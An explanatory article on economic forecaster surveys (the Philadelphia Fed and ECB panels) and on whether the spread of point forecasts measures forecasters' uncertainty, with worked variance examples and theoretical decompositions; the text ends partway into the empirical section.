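# Forecaster disagreement as a measure of uncertainty: economic surveys and AI risk estimates

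## What forecaster surveys record, and how disagreement and uncertainty are measured

Forecaster disagreement is the spread among the predictions that experts make of the same quantity at the same time. If ten economists forecast next year's inflation rate, they will usually give several different numbers. For decades, researchers have used the size of those differences as a measure of how uncertain the future is. This practice assumes that experts differ more when each of them is less sure, which is plausible but may be wrong. Researchers can check this assumption using two long-running surveys of professional economists, in which each forecaster gives both a prediction and a statement of how confident they are in it.

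Experts' estimates of the probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe differ widely, and readers might take that spread as a measure of how little anyone knows. Nobody can yet score those estimates against outcomes. Economic forecasts can be scored every quarter, so we can use them to test how well disagreement measures uncertainty.

### The two surveys

The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, started the older survey in the last quarter of 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, one of the US central bank's regional banks, took it over in 1990 and describes it on its *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page as the oldest quarterly survey of macroeconomic forecasts in the United States. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, put the average panel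 since the takeover at around 40 people. The bank's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) had 37 respondents, and its *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) had 32.

Many of the panelists work for banks, asset managers, consultancies and universities. Those the Philadelphia Fed thanks by name include economists at Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo, the University of Michigan, the Plastics Industry Association and the Citizens Utility Board of Wisconsin. Panelists' individual answers are anonymous, but each is labeled with the forecaster's identification number, so researchers can follow the same forecaster from round to round.

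The European Central Bank (ECB) began its own survey in January 1999. Its respondents come from financial and non-financial institutions, most of them in the euro area, and slightly fewer than 60 answer in an average round. According to Clements and colleagues, the ECB panelists mostly report relying on judgment, while a majority of the American panelists said in a one-off poll that they use a mathematical model and then adjust it by hand.

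Both organisers ask for two kinds of answer. A *point forecast* is a single number, such as 2.3% inflation next year. For a *density forecast*, the forecaster is given a list of ranges, or bins, and enters the percentage chance that the outcome will fall into each, with the chances adding up to 100. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1983), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, give the example of a forecaster in the late 1970s who, for growth in national output at current prices, might have entered 10 for the range from 8 to 9%, 40 for 9 to 10%, 35 for 10 to 11% and 15 for 11 to 12%. Drawn as a bar chart, these chances form a histogram, which is wider when the forecaster is less sure.

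In the US round for the third quarter of 2026, a typical one, the median panelist predicted that the economy would grow at an annual rate of 2.5% in that quarter and 2.3% in the next, and by 2.1% in 2026 as a whole. Panelists also assigned probabilities to 11 ranges of output growth and 10 ranges of unemployment for each year from 2026 to 2029, and to 10 ranges of core inflation (inflation without food and energy) for 2026 and 2027. Finally, they estimated the chance that output would shrink in a given quarter. For the third quarter the mean estimate was 13.3%, down from 25.1% three months earlier, the Philadelphia Fed reported. The fourth-quarter round has since come out, and Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, summarizes it as showing continued growth with little chance of a negative quarter.

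The ECB asks forecasters about inflation, output growth and unemployment. In its third-quarter 2026 report, the ECB (2026) gives the panel's average inflation forecasts as 2.7% for 2026, 2.2% for 2027 and 2.0% for both 2028 and 2031. By the October round, according to trend.at's *EZB hebt Inflationsprognose auf 3,0 Prozent an* (2026), the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 had risen to 3.0% and 2.6%, amid a prolonged energy shock. These forecasts come from outside economists and are separate from the projections made by staff of the euro area's central banks.

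The time between making a forecast and the date it refers to is the *horizon*. American panelists give point forecasts for the current quarter, each of the next four quarters, and whole years, but they give histograms only for whole years. A given year's inflation is therefore the subject of eight successive rounds of histograms, the first nearly two years before the year ends and the last with less than a quarter to go. The histograms tend to narrow from round to round as data for more of the year become available, so researchers need to hold the horizon steady to compare uncertainty across quarters. A rough method, which Clements and colleagues credit to the economists Stefania D'Amico and Athanasios Orphanides, uses the current-year histograms from the first two rounds of a year and the next-year histograms from the last two, which gives horizons of 4, 3, 6 and 5 quarters. The ECB's survey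 avoids most of this problem because, besides calendar years, the ECB asks for point forecasts and histograms for one and two years beyond the latest available data, and those horizons stay the same from round to round.

### Why spread became a stand-in for uncertainty

Surveys like these two are exceptions, because most organisers collect only point forecasts and don't ask how confident forecasters are. Researchers who need a measure of uncertainty for a particular country or variable therefore often have only the spread of those forecasts. By the early 1980s, economists were routinely using the variance of price forecasts across respondents to measure "inflation uncertainty", and Clements and colleagues found the practice still common four decades later. Researchers can instead use statistical models to estimate uncertainty from the past volatility of a series, but these estimates may lag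 behind the forecasters' own when the economy changes abruptly.

Zarnowitz and Lambros objected that the spread of point forecasts does not directly measure uncertainty, which they defined as how widely a single forecaster's probabilities range over the possible outcomes. They defined consensus as how closely different forecasters' point forecasts agree. The two are logically independent, so forecasters who are each very uncertain can still give similar point forecasts.

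Disagreement among forecasters can differ greatly from the uncertainty each of them reports, as two invented panels show. In the first, three economists all forecast inflation of 2.5%, and each considers the ranges 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5% equally likely. Their disagreement is zero, but each economist's forecast distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. In the second, the economists forecast 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5%, and each sees a 90% chance that inflation will land within a third of a percentage point of their own forecast. The standard deviation across their point forecasts is 1.0, but that of each economist's own distribution is only about 0.2. Someone who saw only the point forecasts would wrongly conclude that the second panel's economists were the more uncertain ones.

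Zarnowitz and Lambros described these two cases along with the two in which agreement and confidence match. Disagreement is a safe proxy for uncertainty only if real panels mostly fall into the matching cases. Zarnowitz and Lambros also had a reason to expect real panels like the first invented one, in which forecasters agree but are individually unsure. Forecasters read the same official statistics, use similar models and hear about one another's predictions, which pulls their point forecasts together without improving anyone's knowledge of the future. Some may even move closer to the others when little can be known, because they would rather not be wrong alone. But uncertainty could just as easily lead forecasters to make more varied predictions. Data must settle the question, and the pair's own first look at the data gave mixed results.

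In ordinary economic usage, a *consensus forecast* is the mean or median of a panel's point forecasts, whether or not the panelists agree. If half of a panel predicts 1% and the other half predicts 4%, the mean consensus forecast is 2.5%, which no panelist predicted. The spread of the forecasts is better called *disagreement*.

### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is the distance from the lowest forecast to the highest. In the third quarter of 2026 half of the 24 panelists who answered a question on the natural rate of unemployment (the rate that prevails when the economy is in balance) were using the concept in their forecasts, and their estimates ran from 3.7 to 4.5%, as the Philadelphia Fed reported. A range of this kind depends on just two people, however, and researchers generally prefer the standard deviation of the point forecasts. For N forecasters with forecasts f₁ to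 f_N and mean f̄, it is

s = √[ Σ(fᵢ − f̄)² / (N − 1) ]

and its square is the variance.

The standard deviation gives outlying forecasts a lot of weight because it squares each forecast's distance from the mean. In an invented panel with forecasts of 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6%, the standard deviation is 0.32. If only the last forecast changes, from 2.6 to 3.6, the standard deviation more than doubles, to 0.71. The *interquartile range*, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the forecasts, stays at 0.4. The *quasi-standard deviation* is less sensitive to outliers than the standard deviation but more sensitive than the interquartile range. It is half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles, which equals one standard deviation when the forecasts follow a normal curve. In the example it rises from 0.27 to 0.45 (with straight-line interpolation between neighbouring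 forecasts). The main argument for the percentile measures is that, with only 30 or 40 panelists, one outlier can move the standard deviation noticeably. The argument against them is that they give less weight to an outlying forecaster who may have noticed something the others missed.

All of these measures describe a panel. Clements and colleagues also describe measures for a single forecaster, such as the average absolute gap between one person's forecast and everyone else's. In the panel with the outlier, that gap is 1.5 points for the forecaster at 3.6% and 0.55 for the one at 2.2%. A more elaborate version covers several variables at once. If forecasts of high growth and low unemployment usually go together across the panel, a forecaster who expects unusually high growth counts as disagreeing less if they also expect low unemployment. Researchers can also compare entire histograms, which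 may show that two people with the same point forecast still disagree.

Forecasters can agree closely and still be uncertain. About 65% of the ECB's respondents in the third quarter of 2026 gave exactly 2.0% as their longer-term inflation forecast, up from about 55% in the previous round. The ECB's target is 2%, so the figure indicates that these economists expect the bank to hit it on average. Only their histograms show how large a miss they would find unsurprising.

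Point forecasts are also ambiguous, because neither organiser specifies whether the number should be the mean of the forecaster's probabilities, the median or the single most likely value. Suppose two economists both assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the ranges 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5%. If one reports the mean, 3.2%, and the other reports the middle of the likeliest range, 2.5%, their forecasts differ by 0.7 percentage points even though their beliefs are identical. Clements and colleagues note that when the ECB asked its panel in 2008, 2013 and 2018 which measure they reported, most respondents at first said the mean, but the median and the mode have since become more common. No such information exists for the American panel. The problem is worst when forecasters see risks as lopsided, since the mean, median and mode coincide for a symmetrical histogram with a single peak.

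### From a histogram to a number

To measure how uncertain one forecaster is, researchers compute the variance of that person's histogram. The difficulty is that the forecaster has stated how much probability lies in each bin and has not stated where in the bin it lies. One convention places it all at the midpoint. With probability pₖ on a bin whose midpoint is mₖ, the mean and variance are

μ = Σ pₖmₖ  and  σ² = Σ pₖ(mₖ − μ)².

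Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to inflation of 1–2%, 2–3% and 3–4%. The midpoints are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so the mean is 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 3.5 = 2.5. The variance is 0.25 × 1² + 0.5 × 0² + 0.25 × 1² = 0.5.

The other common convention spreads the probability evenly across each bin. The mean does not change, but the variance increases by w²/12, where w is the bin width, because it now includes the spread inside the bins. Here w is 1, so the variance rises by 0.083 to 0.58, and the standard deviation rises from 0.71 to 0.76. If all the bins have the same width, the two variances differ by the same constant for every forecaster in every round. The choice of convention therefore changes the level of measured variance but not its movements over time. This fits a finding by the economist Alexander Glas, cited by Clements and colleagues, that variance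 estimates are not very sensitive to the choice.

A third approach fits a smooth curve, typically a normal or beta distribution, to the histogram and uses the curve's variance. Another option is to use the histogram's interquartile range instead of a variance. In the worked example, with probability spread evenly, the quartiles are 2 and 3, so the interquartile range is 1.

The mean of the individual variances across the panel is *average individual uncertainty*, and from here on "uncertainty" without further qualification means this quantity. Zarnowitz and Lambros instead averaged the standard deviations, while others use the square root of the average variance or the median of the individual interquartile ranges. For two forecasters with variances of 0.25 and 1.00, the average variance is 0.625 and its square root is 0.79, whereas the average standard deviation is 0.75. Differences of that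 size seldom matter, but they are a reason to check which measure a study reports.

None of these can be read off the charts that the survey organisers publish, which show the average probability that the panel attached to each range. This is the *pooled distribution*. It is wide when individual forecasters are unsure, but also when they are confident and far apart, as in the second invented panel. Distinguishing these cases requires the individual replies, which both organisers make public.

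### Where histograms go wrong

The lowest and highest bins are usually open-ended, such as "5% or more", so they have no midpoint until the analyst chooses an endpoint. Analysts often make the open bin as wide as its neighbours, or twice as wide. This choice is harmless when hardly anyone puts probability there, but even a modest probability can make the variance depend heavily on the endpoint. Suppose a forecaster puts 0.8 on inflation between 4.5 and 5% and 0.2 on 5% or more. With the probability in each bin placed at its midpoint, the variance is 0.04 if the top bin ends at 5.5% and 0.09 if it ends at 6%. In *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, Vansteenberghe (2026) closes the ECB's top inflation bin at 10.62%, the highest euro area rate in the sample, which gives the same answer a variance of 1.50. The interquartile range is 0.31 in all three cases, because it does not depend on where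 an open bin ends if that bin holds less than a quarter of the probability.

Forecasts pile up in the open bins during crises, when a measure of uncertainty is most needed. In the ECB's first round of 2009, many forecasts of output growth fell in the bottom bin because the grid did not extend low enough to cover the recession forecasters expected. In 2022 and 2023, inflation forecasts piled up in the top bin. Vansteenberghe advises treating measured uncertainty in those rounds as an order of magnitude, and excludes the last quarter of 2022, when the consensus forecast was 5.01%, just inside the open bin. A study that compares disagreement with uncertainty therefore has its least reliable measurements in the episodes when both are likely to change most.

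Organisers also change the bins from time to time. Clements and colleagues record three changes of bin width in the American histograms for inflation in the GDP price index. The right-hand column below shows, for each width, the variance of a forecast whose probability is all spread evenly across a single bin.

| Period | Width of interior bins (percentage points) | Variance of a one-bin answer |
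|---|---|---|
| 1968 Q4 to 1981 Q2 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 1981 Q3 to 1991 Q4 | 2 | 0.333 |
| 1992 Q1 to 2013 Q4 | 1 | 0.083 |
| From 2014 Q1 | 0.5 | 0.021 |

The effect is smaller for forecasters who use many bins, but it does not vanish, and it can be mistaken for a response to economic news. Vansteenberghe traces a break in measured uncertainty in the American data to the halving of the bins in 2014, though one could easily attribute it to the numerical inflation goal that the Federal Reserve announced in January 2012. Both organisers also altered some of their grids from the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic pushed forecasts far outside the usual ranges, and the ECB shifted its inflation bins by a quarter of a point in the last quarter of 2024.

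When a forecaster uses only one or two bins, the estimated variance depends heavily on how researchers assume the probability is spread within them. A reply with 100 in a single one-point bin has a variance of zero if all the probability sits at the midpoint and 0.083 if it is spread evenly. A reply split equally between two neighbouring one-point bins has a variance of 0.25 with the probability at the midpoints, 0.33 with it spread evenly, and 0.17 with a symmetrical triangle drawn over the pair. Researchers use shapes like the triangle for these replies because normal and beta curves need at least three bins to fit. This is a minor problem for the ECB's inflation data, where forecasters use nearly six bins on average. It mattered more in the early American work, where Zarnowitz and Lambros excluded 116 replies that had a single entry of 100 and kept 3,378. If those forecasters meant what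 they wrote, the study lost its most confident respondents and slightly overstated average uncertainty, but the forms give no way to tell whether they did or were merely in a hurry, in which case it was right to exclude them.

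## How disagreement and uncertainty are related in theory

Even if every forecaster filled in a perfect histogram, a researcher would still have to decide whose uncertainty disagreement should measure. It might be the uncertainty of a typical panelist, that of a reader who merges all the histograms into one, or the error that a user of the consensus forecast should expect. A short formula links disagreement to each of these. The formulas look alike and are easy to confuse, but only one depends on assumptions about forecasters' errors.

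Below, D is disagreement, measured as the variance of the point forecasts with divisor N − 1, and U is average individual uncertainty. When forecasts are in per cent, both are in squared percentage points.

### Merging the histograms

One can draw a number from the pooled distribution by picking a forecaster at random and then drawing an outcome from that person's histogram. The result varies both because each histogram has some width and because the histograms have different centres. The econometrician Kenneth Wallis separated these two sources of variation in a 2005 decomposition that Clements and colleagues restate.

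Suppose forecaster i's distribution has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and the pooled distribution has mean μ̄. For an outcome x drawn from forecaster i's distribution,

x − μ̄ = (x − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − μ̄).

Squaring this and averaging over forecaster i's distribution gives σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ̄)². The cross term vanishes because x equals μᵢ on average. Averaging again, over the N forecasters, gives

pooled variance = (1/N) Σσᵢ² + (1/N) Σ(μᵢ − μ̄)²,

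which is average individual uncertainty plus disagreement. Disagreement here has the divisor N, which makes it slightly smaller than D. It also refers to the means of the histograms, so point forecasts can replace them only if forecasters report their means, and many don't.

In the first of the two invented panels described earlier, the economists agreed on 2.5%, but each was very unsure. Their pooled variance is 2.08, all of it from individual uncertainty. In the second panel, the economists were confident, but their forecasts were a percentage point apart. Their pooled variance is 0.04 + 0.67 = 0.71, nearly all of it from disagreement.

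The formula holds however the economy behaves and however good the forecasters are. It also holds for any combination of disagreement and uncertainty, so it can't be used to determine whether disagreement is a good proxy for uncertainty. It is most useful for reading the pooled charts that survey organisers publish because, as Clements and colleagues note, Wallis found that changes in the pooled variance mostly reflect shifts in disagreement. Researchers can also subtract disagreement from the pooled variance to recover U. This avoids fitting curves to individual replies that use only one or two bins, because the pooled histogram almost always covers more than three.

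The variance version counts no disagreement between two forecasters whose histograms have the same mean, even if one histogram is five times as wide as the other. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement* (2024) extends the result to a broad family of scoring rules, which are formulas for grading a probability forecast against the outcome. For each rule, the spread of the pooled distribution is the average spread of the individual distributions plus a measure of how far those distributions differ. Wallis's decomposition is the special case for squared error, and other rules in the family can also register differences in width.

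### Shared and separate errors

Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, asked how disagreement relates to the uncertainty of a typical panelist. They split each forecast error into two parts. If y is the outcome and fᵢ is forecaster i's prediction, then

y − fᵢ = λ + εᵢ.

The common shock λ is whatever nobody on the panel foresaw, such as a sudden jump in oil prices. The idiosyncratic error εᵢ comes from forecaster i's own data, model or judgment. To get from this split to a formula for uncertainty, one needs the following assumptions:

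- No forecaster has a bias, so λ and every εᵢ average zero.
- The common shock moves every forecaster's error by the same amount.
- The idiosyncratic errors of different forecasters are uncorrelated.
- The idiosyncratic errors are also uncorrelated with the common shock.
- Each forecaster reports a variance equal to the true variance of their own errors.

Forecasters may still differ in skill, because nothing requires their idiosyncratic errors to have the same variance.

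Let C be the variance of the common shock. Since the two parts of the error are uncorrelated, the variance of forecaster i's error is C plus the variance of εᵢ, and average individual uncertainty U is C plus the average idiosyncratic variance. Disagreement contains only the idiosyncratic part. When we compare one forecast with the consensus, the common shock cancels:

fᵢ − f̄ = −(εᵢ − ε̄).

With the divisor N − 1, the expected variance of these differences is exactly the average idiosyncratic variance. Therefore

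U = D + C.

The equation holds for expected disagreement, so D in any one survey can be above or below its expected value by chance, especially in a small panel. If the assumptions hold, disagreement understates a typical panelist's uncertainty by the variance of the shocks that nobody foresaw.

The second invented panel violates these assumptions. Its U is 0.04 and its D is 1.0, so C would have to be −0.96, but C is a variance and can't be negative. Economists whose forecasts are a full point apart can't all be right to be 90% sure that their forecasts will be within a third of a point of the outcome. At least some of them must be overconfident, biased or both. The same conclusion applies to a real panel whose disagreement is well above its reported uncertainty in survey after survey.

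The assumption that idiosyncratic errors are uncorrelated can fail without leaving any such trace. If half the panel uses the same flawed model, the flaw pushes their forecasts in the same direction, causing errors that are neither common to the whole panel nor independent. If the whole panel uses it, the flaw becomes part of λ and has no effect on disagreement. Bias seems to matter less. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, allow each forecaster a bias that changes over time. They found that this bias contributed very little compared with the common and idiosyncratic errors in forecasts of US output growth and inflation.

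### Errors after the fact

Once the outcome is known, disagreement has an exact relation to the panel's errors. The identity goes back to Engle (1983), in *Estimates of the Variance of U.S. Inflation Based upon the ARCH Model*. Each forecaster's error is the consensus error plus that forecaster's distance from the consensus:

y − fᵢ = (y − f̄) + (f̄ − fᵢ).

If we square both sides and average over the panel, the cross term drops out, because distances from a mean add up to zero. This leaves

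average squared error = squared consensus error + disagreement,

with disagreement again having the divisor N. The forecasters may be biased, overconfident or copying one another, and the identity will still hold for every panel and every outcome.

A panel that forecasts 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6% has a disagreement of 0.08. If the outcome is 2.2%, the consensus is exactly right and the average squared error is also 0.08. If the outcome is 3.0%, the squared consensus error is 0.64 and the average squared error is 0.72. The panel's average squared error therefore can't be lower than its disagreement, but it can be higher by any amount, because it also includes the squared consensus error, which nobody knows in advance.

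The same identity appears outside economics. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, calls disagreement "prediction diversity" and subtracts it from the average error to get the group's error. Because any disagreement makes the consensus more accurate than the average panelist, the essay considers whether people can justify keeping their own estimates. The identity does not rule that out, since a particular panelist can still be more accurate than the consensus. When the outcome is 3.0%, the forecaster at 2.6% has a squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.64 for the consensus.

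### Three variances for one panel

For GDP forecasts made four quarters ahead in the American survey, Lahiri and Sheng found that individual uncertainty averaged 1.25 and disagreement averaged 0.37, both measured as variances. Disagreement therefore made up about 30% of the variance, and their formula attributes the remaining 0.88 to common shocks. In standard deviations, disagreement was 0.61 and uncertainty was 1.12, a ratio of 54%. Disagreement will therefore look like a better substitute for uncertainty in a study that reports standard deviations than in one that reports variances.

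If the formula's assumptions hold, we can calculate the other variances from the same two averages. The consensus of N forecasters has an error variance of C + D/N, because averaging reduces the idiosyncratic errors but not the common shock.

| Quantity | Formula | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a 40-person consensus | C + D/40 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Average individual uncertainty | C + D | 1.25 | 1.12 |
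| Pooled distribution | C + 2D | 1.62 | 1.27 |

Wallis's formula strictly requires disagreement to be computed with the divisor N, which gives a pooled variance of 1.61. These figures are consistent with Engle's identity, since the average squared consensus error of 0.89 and the disagreement of 0.36, also computed with N, add up to 1.25.

Disagreement enters the pooled variance twice, because each panelist's reported variance already allows for their own idiosyncratic error, and pooling adds the spread those errors cause. Someone who used the pooled distribution to estimate the consensus forecast's error would expect a standard deviation of 1.27, when the true figure was 0.94. If errors are normally distributed, the resulting 95% range would extend 2.5 percentage points either side of the forecast, when 1.8 would be enough.

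Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, prove more generally that if forecasters report the right variances on average, the pooled variance is too high and the disagreement term adds to the excess. They propose removing that term, which amounts to moving all the distributions to a common centre before averaging them. In the example, this lowers the variance from 1.62 to 1.25, still above 0.89. They found that this "centered" pool outperformed the ordinary one in simulations and when applied to inflation.

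Their argument depends on forecasters knowing how wrong they are likely to be. If each panelist instead ignores the possibility of personal error, they report only the common-shock variance, 0.88. Adding the disagreement of 0.37 restores the variance that these overconfident panelists left out and gives a pooled variance of 1.25, which is exactly right for a typical panelist. Whether a pooled forecast should include disagreement therefore depends partly on how well calibrated the panel is, which is an empirical question.

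Lahiri and colleagues argue instead that a policymaker with many expert forecasts should adopt the uncertainty of a panelist chosen at random, here 1.25, even when using the average forecast. The usual measure, the past error variance of the consensus, leaves out nearly all the idiosyncratic error when the panel is large. They point to the statistical practice of averaging over competing models, which counts differences between models as uncertainty, and to central banks that publish ranges around their forecasts. But if the panel's idiosyncratic errors are independent, the consensus does have the smaller error variance. Their recommendation makes more sense for a policymaker who doubts that the errors will cancel, or who will end up relying on one forecaster's account of the economy.

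Since November 2007, members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee have had to judge whether the uncertainty around their projections is higher than, lower than or similar to the historical norm. The economists David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip calculate that norm by averaging the root mean squared errors of several forecasters. Lahiri and colleagues show that this method gives too low a figure when forecasters differ in accuracy. If two forecasters have errors of 1 and 2 points, the method gives 1.5, while the root of their average squared error is 1.58.

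### When better information increases disagreement

Lahiri and Sheng's equation lets D and C vary independently. A model from accounting research relates them by deriving both from what forecasters know. *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) develops this model for analysts who predict company earnings, but the model applies to any quantity whose forecast errors are normally distributed.

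All the forecasters share some public information, which on its own would give an estimate y₀ with error variance 1/a. The number a is the *precision* of the public information, and a higher value means better information. Each forecaster also sees a private signal zᵢ, equal to the outcome plus an independent error with variance 1/b, so b is the precision of private information. The best forecast weights each source by its precision:

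fᵢ = (a·y₀ + b·zᵢ) / (a + b).

The error of this forecast has a shared part, which comes from the public information, and a separate part, which comes from the private signal. Their variances are

C = a/(a + b)²  and  D = b/(a + b)²,

and their sum is U = 1/(a + b). Better information of either kind always reduces uncertainty, but its effect on disagreement is less simple. The table holds public precision at a = 1 and improves the private signals.

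| Private precision b | Uncertainty U | Disagreement D | Common variance C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Disagreement is 0.16 both when U is 0.8 (b = 0.25) and when U is 0.2 (b = 4). At b = 0.25, private signals are poor, so forecasters give them little weight and stay near the public estimate. At b = 4, forecasters rely on their private signals, which are good enough to keep everyone near the truth. Someone who saw only the point forecasts could not tell these panels apart, although one is four times as uncertain as the other. As b increases from 0.25 to 4, disagreement rises until private information is as precise as public information and then falls.

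Better public information, such as more precise data from a statistical office, lowers both uncertainty and disagreement. With b fixed at 1, raising a from 1 to 3 lowers U from 0.5 to 0.25 and D from 0.25 to 0.06. When forecasters improve their own research, uncertainty and disagreement can move in opposite directions, provided that the research is still less precise than the public information.

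Barron and colleagues also show how to recover uncertainty from data that most surveys do collect. In their model,

U = (1 − 1/N)·D + expected squared error of the consensus.

For a panel of 40, the expected squared consensus error is 0.64 when b = 0.25 and 0.04 when b = 4, so past errors easily separate two cases that can't be distinguished by disagreement alone. The method needs many forecasts, since any single squared error depends mostly on luck, and it works only after the outcomes are known. Barron and colleagues add that bias inflates the estimate of uncertainty and that herding makes public and private information harder to separate, because an analyst who copies a colleague makes a private signal partly public. They also assume that any information two forecasters share is shared by all, which rules out schools of thought within the panel.

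### Level and movement

A proxy can be far from the true level of uncertainty and still rise and fall with it. If disagreement (D) rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the rest of uncertainty (C) stays at 2.0, total uncertainty rises from 2.2 to 2.6. Disagreement is less than a quarter of the total throughout, but it accounts for the entire increase. If D instead stays at 0.4 while C rises from 0.1 to 2.0, disagreement starts close to the total of 0.5 but does not change as the total rises to 2.4.

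What matters for movement is therefore how much C varies, and whether it varies with D. If a researcher regresses uncertainty on disagreement over many surveys, U = D + C implies a slope of

1 + Cov(C, D) / Var(D).

The slope is 1 if C is constant or varies independently of D. It exceeds 1 if C and D tend to rise together, as when turbulent times increase both, and it is negative if C tends to rise by more than D falls. Disagreement can be a poor proxy even when the slope is 1. If C varies independently of D and its standard deviation is three times as large, disagreement explains only a tenth of the variance of uncertainty (an R² of 0.1). Clements and colleagues therefore judge the proxy by both the slope and the R².

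Lahiri and Sheng concluded that disagreement should track uncertainty well in stable periods but poorly when the volatility of common shocks is changing. They then tested this with regressions on the American survey. If they are right, disagreement is least reliable as a measure of uncertainty at the onset of a crisis.

How much the gap between disagreement and uncertainty matters depends on how the measure is used. An economist studying whether firms invest less when uncertainty rises needs only the changes in uncertainty, so a constant gap does not matter. A central bank drawing a range around its forecast needs the level. So does anyone with a single survey on a single question, because one survey cannot show changes over time.

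### Why the gap should widen with the horizon

The common shock in a forecast made four quarters ahead is the accumulated effect of everything unforeseen that happens in those four quarters. Lahiri and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of shocks, one for each period between the forecast and the target date. If the shocks are uncorrelated, the variance of the sum is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. Making the forecast a quarter earlier adds another term, which cannot be negative, so C, the variance of the common shock, rises or stays the same as the horizon lengthens.

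Forecast error variance rises faster with the horizon when the effects of shocks last longer. Suppose that each quarter a variable closes a fifth of the gap to its long-run average and then receives a new shock with variance 0.36. A forecaster who knows today's value faces an error variance of 0.36 one quarter ahead, 0.59 at two quarters, 0.83 at four and 0.97 at eight. The variance levels off at 1 because the effects of early shocks fade before the target date. If shocks were permanent, the variance would keep growing in proportion to the horizon, reaching 2.88 at eight quarters.

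Idiosyncratic errors have no similar reason to accumulate as the horizon lengthens. They come from differences in data, models and judgment on the day of the forecast, and a longer horizon may shrink them because forecasters give current conditions less weight. Disagreement should therefore be a smaller fraction of uncertainty in long-range forecasts. Barron and colleagues cite work by Donal Byard on company earnings that gives some support for this. Private information made up 20% of the total precision of analysts' information a year before annual results came out, and 56% immediately before. In the signal model that share equals D/U, so disagreement would have risen from a fifth of uncertainty to more than half as the horizon shortened.

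### Agreement through old information

Disagreement and uncertainty can also move in opposite directions just because a panel's information gets older. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026) model this in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*. Their forecasters all know how the economy works and observe it without error, but they last observed it at different times.

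Forecasters can agree more closely as they become less certain. Suppose inflation tends to return to 2%, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each quarter. One forecaster last saw it a quarter ago, at 5%, and predicts 4.4% for today. Another last saw it three quarters ago, at 3%, and predicts 2.5%, so they differ by 1.9 points. If the same readings were four and six quarters old, the forecasts would be 3.2% and 2.3%. If they were ten and twelve quarters old, the forecasts would be 2.3% and 2.1%. The forecasts converge because older readings provide less information about inflation today, so both forecasters rely more on the long-run average.

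In general, let S² be the variance of the variable around its long-run average and ρ the fraction of a deviation that survives each period, 0.8 in the example. A forecaster whose information is m periods old has an error variance of S²(1 − ρ²ᵐ), which rises towards S² as m grows. For a second forecaster whose information is g periods older, the expected squared difference between the two forecasts is

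S²·ρ²ᵐ·(1 − ρ²ᵍ),

which shrinks towards zero as m grows. The paper gives figures for S² = 1, ρ = 0.8 and an age difference of two periods. The table converts them to U and D (for two forecasts, D is half the squared difference).

| Age of the two forecasters' information | Average uncertainty U | Disagreement D | Common variance C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 periods | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 4 and 6 periods | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

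These figures satisfy U = D + C. The common variance, C, is the error variance of the better-informed forecaster, because it reflects the shocks that neither forecaster has seen. As the information ages, C rises by more than D falls, so uncertainty rises while disagreement falls, and a regression of uncertainty on disagreement has a negative slope. Shrestha and colleagues call this result "stale consensus".

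The effect requires a variable that returns to a long-run average. If shocks are permanent, there is no such average, and the expected disagreement between two forecasters whose information differs in age by two periods does not depend on how old that information is. The forecasters must also agree on what the long-run average is. If one believed that inflation settles at 2% and the other at 3%, their forecasts would differ by one percentage point when both relied on old information.

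Professional forecasters see new official data every month, so in an ordinary quarter their information is probably never old enough for the effect to be large. The effect is more likely to appear in long-range forecasts, because today's data are no more useful for predicting inflation five years from now than five-year-old data are for predicting inflation today. The many ECB panelists who gave exactly 2.0% as their longer-term inflation forecast may be an example. Shrestha and colleagues suggest a direct test, which is to compare surveys with the same disagreement and check whether errors are larger where the forecasters' information was older, as the effect predicts. They have not carried it out.

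## Whether disagreement moves with the uncertainty forecasters report

The formulas do not determine how much the variance of common shocks changes over time, or whether it changes along with disagreement. Researchers have studied these questions mainly with the American and ECB surveys and the Bank of England's Survey of External Forecasters, which has collected both point forecasts and histograms since 1996. American data have given mixed results, and most tests on European data have found a weak relationship between disagreement and reported uncertainty.

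### The standard test

For each survey round t, the researcher computes average individual uncertainty U and disagreement D, and then fits the line

Uₜ = α + βDₜ + eₜ.

The slope β is the average rise in uncertainty when disagreement rises by one unit. R² is the share of the variation in uncertainty that the line accounts for. The two are related by

β = r × (standard deviation of U over time) / (standard deviation of D over time),

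where r is the correlation and r² equals R². If uncertainty follows disagreement exactly but moves only a tenth as much, R² is 1 and the slope is 0.1. Disagreement then ranks the quarters correctly but greatly exaggerates the swings. Statistical significance settles little, because a slope can differ clearly from zero while R² stays low. With an R² of 0.2, someone who knows the level of disagreement can guess uncertainty with a typical error only 11% smaller than someone who always guesses the average.

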